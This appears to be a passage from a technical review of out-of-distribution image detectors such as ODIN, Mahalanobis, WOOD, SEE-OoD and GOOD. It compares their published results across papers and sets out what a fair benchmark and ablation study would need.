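Song and colleagues tuned ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on 1,000 pairs of familiar and OOD images, which is more real outliers than SEE-OoD had for training at the smaller sample sizes. The plain energy score had no settings to tune, so it is the cleanest baseline that uses no outliers. The tables omit plain maximum softmax, which is binary WOOD without its outlier term, so it is hard to tell whether the few outliers WOOD used made it better or worse, and by how much.

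Song and colleagues write that every method reached state-of-the-art classification accuracy after enough training, but neither they nor Wang and colleagues report accuracy numbers. Readers can't infer accuracy from TNR, because a familiar image counts as a success whenever the detector accepts it, even if an eight-class classifier then gives it the wrong label.

### Why figures from different papers do not form a ranking

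The two papers have two dataset pairs in common, so readers can check how well results carry over from one paper to the other. The figures are TPR (%) at 95% TNR. In the 2023 column, the WOOD results use 4,096 outliers per class.

| Familiar and OOD data | Detector | Wang and colleagues, 2021 | Song and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FashionMNIST | ODIN | 12.5 | 94.7 |
| | Mahalanobis | 100.0 | 100.0 |
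| | WOOD, binary | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | ODIN | 84.1 | 81.5 |
| | Mahalanobis | 81.3 | 88.1 |
| | WOOD, binary | 99.95 | 99.56 |

Most of the figures agree reasonably well, but on the same pair of datasets, ODIN rejected 12.5% of the clothing pictures in one paper and 94.7% in the other. Song and colleagues describe how they tuned ODIN and Wang and colleagues do not, so tuning is a likely cause of the difference.

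WOOD's results held up, but the replication was not independent because Wenbo Sun and Judy Jin co-wrote both papers. Their involvement also makes it unlikely that Song and colleagues misunderstood how to run WOOD.

One detector's result can differ by 82 points on the same data, and comparisons across different data are even less reliable because the choice of OOD images alone can change a score substantially. In the ImageNet-100 experiments of Gao and colleagues, who developed GOOD, the maximum-softmax baseline, applied to one unchanged classifier, had an FPR95 of 31.8% on iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals), 47.1% on Places and 47.6% on SUN (both collections of scenes), and 65.8% on textures. A paper that tested only on iNaturalist would therefore report about half the false-positive rate for this baseline that a paper testing only on textures would.

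Detectors also tend to do worse when the OOD images resemble the familiar ones, some more than others. In Song and colleagues' tests, the Mahalanobis detector rejected every clothing picture when the familiar data were digits, but only 21.6% of the eights and nines when the familiar data were the other house-number digits. It would rank among the best detectors on the first test and the worst on the second.

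The network also affects how far a method outperforms others, as Gao, He and Pu found when they tested OTOD with two networks on CIFAR-10. Pretraining further complicates comparisons because a network trained on a huge collection of web images may already have useful features for the "unfamiliar" classes, whereas the DenseNets in the WOOD and SEE-OoD experiments learned only from each test's data.

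The methods probably differ most in their access to outliers. Because of this and the different images used, the FPR95 results of SEE-OoD and GOOD are not directly comparable. SEE-OoD reached 0.15% on FashionMNIST, which has small grey pictures, after training on real examples of both OOD classes. GOOD reached 30.8% on ImageNet-100 with the energy score, but it trained without real outliers and was tested on four unfamiliar collections of colour photographs.

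A shared benchmark such as OpenOOD removes many of these differences by fixing the datasets and the evaluation code. Neither the WOOD paper nor the SEE-OoD paper reports results on it, so their published figures can't be compared directly with those of detectors tested on it. SEE-OoD would also need a special track because it uses small outlier samples, while ordinary outlier exposure assumes a large and varied collection. SEE-OoD has no public code, so anyone adding it to the benchmark would first have to decide which sign to give the discriminator's term for generated images.

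### What a fair test would require

A fair test would give every method the same outliers. If the limit is 16 images, outlier exposure, energy fine-tuning, WOOD and SEE-OoD should all train on the same 16, and no baseline should have another 1,000 for tuning. The comparison should still include a detector that uses no outliers, because on SVHN the plain energy score beat two methods that used them.

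The test outliers should come from classes that appear nowhere in training. Ten-class datasets are too small for this because tuning needs its own outlier classes, but CIFAR-100 would be large enough. One could use 60 of its classes as familiar classes, 10 as training outliers, 10 for tuning and 20 for the final test, then repeat the experiment with different class assignments. Results for observed and unobserved classes should be in separate columns. Song and colleagues average the two together, so WOOD can score 66.2% on FashionMNIST with a rate of about 32% on boots.

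The test should also include a few unrelated datasets, since a detector can learn to reject near-OOD images and still accept very strange ones. SEE-OoD's generator has produced images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. Testing it on larger photographs would show whether it can still help when realistic images are much harder to generate.

All methods also need the same network, optimiser, number of passes and effort spent on tuning. With those fixed, a series of small changes would show where any improvement comes from:

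| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax without outliers, and outlier exposure | the value of the real outliers |
| Outlier exposure and WOOD | the value of the Wasserstein score as a loss |
| WOOD with and without distorted copies of the outliers | the value of simple augmentation |
| SEE-OoD with $\beta_z=0$ and with $\beta_z=0.001$ | the value of the generator |
| SEE-OoD and WOOD with augmentation | whether the generator is worth its extra cost |
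| SEE-OoD with each sign for the generated images | which version of the objective works |

The most important comparison for SEE-OoD is with $\beta_z=0$. If the detector still rejected 95% of the outliers on SVHN with $\beta_z=0$ and eight outliers per class, the generator would have contributed nothing, and the improvement over WOOD would have come from the training settings.

Each run should draw a new set of outliers as well as new starting weights, because a network may learn much more from four typical eights than from four blurred ones. Song and colleagues do not say whether their three runs used different outliers. If all three used the same images, the reported deviations understate how much a user's result could vary.

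Three runs are enough to detect a difference as large as 26 points, but not enough for reliable comparisons with the smallest samples. The deviation of 6.6 points on SVHN with four outliers per class corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 10 points between runs. Measuring the difference from WOOD with a standard error of 2.5 points would take about 16 runs of each method. This would be feasible because SEE-OoD needs only 16 passes per run on small images.

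The threshold should come from familiar images that were not used for training or testing. Researchers should report how many familiar test images the detector accepts, how many the classifier labels correctly, and the TPR at both 95% and 99% TNR. The 99% figure matters in practice because a factory that inspects 10,000 normal parts a day would have 100 false alarms at 99% TNR, compared with 500 at 95%. The published detectors also differ most at 99% TNR.
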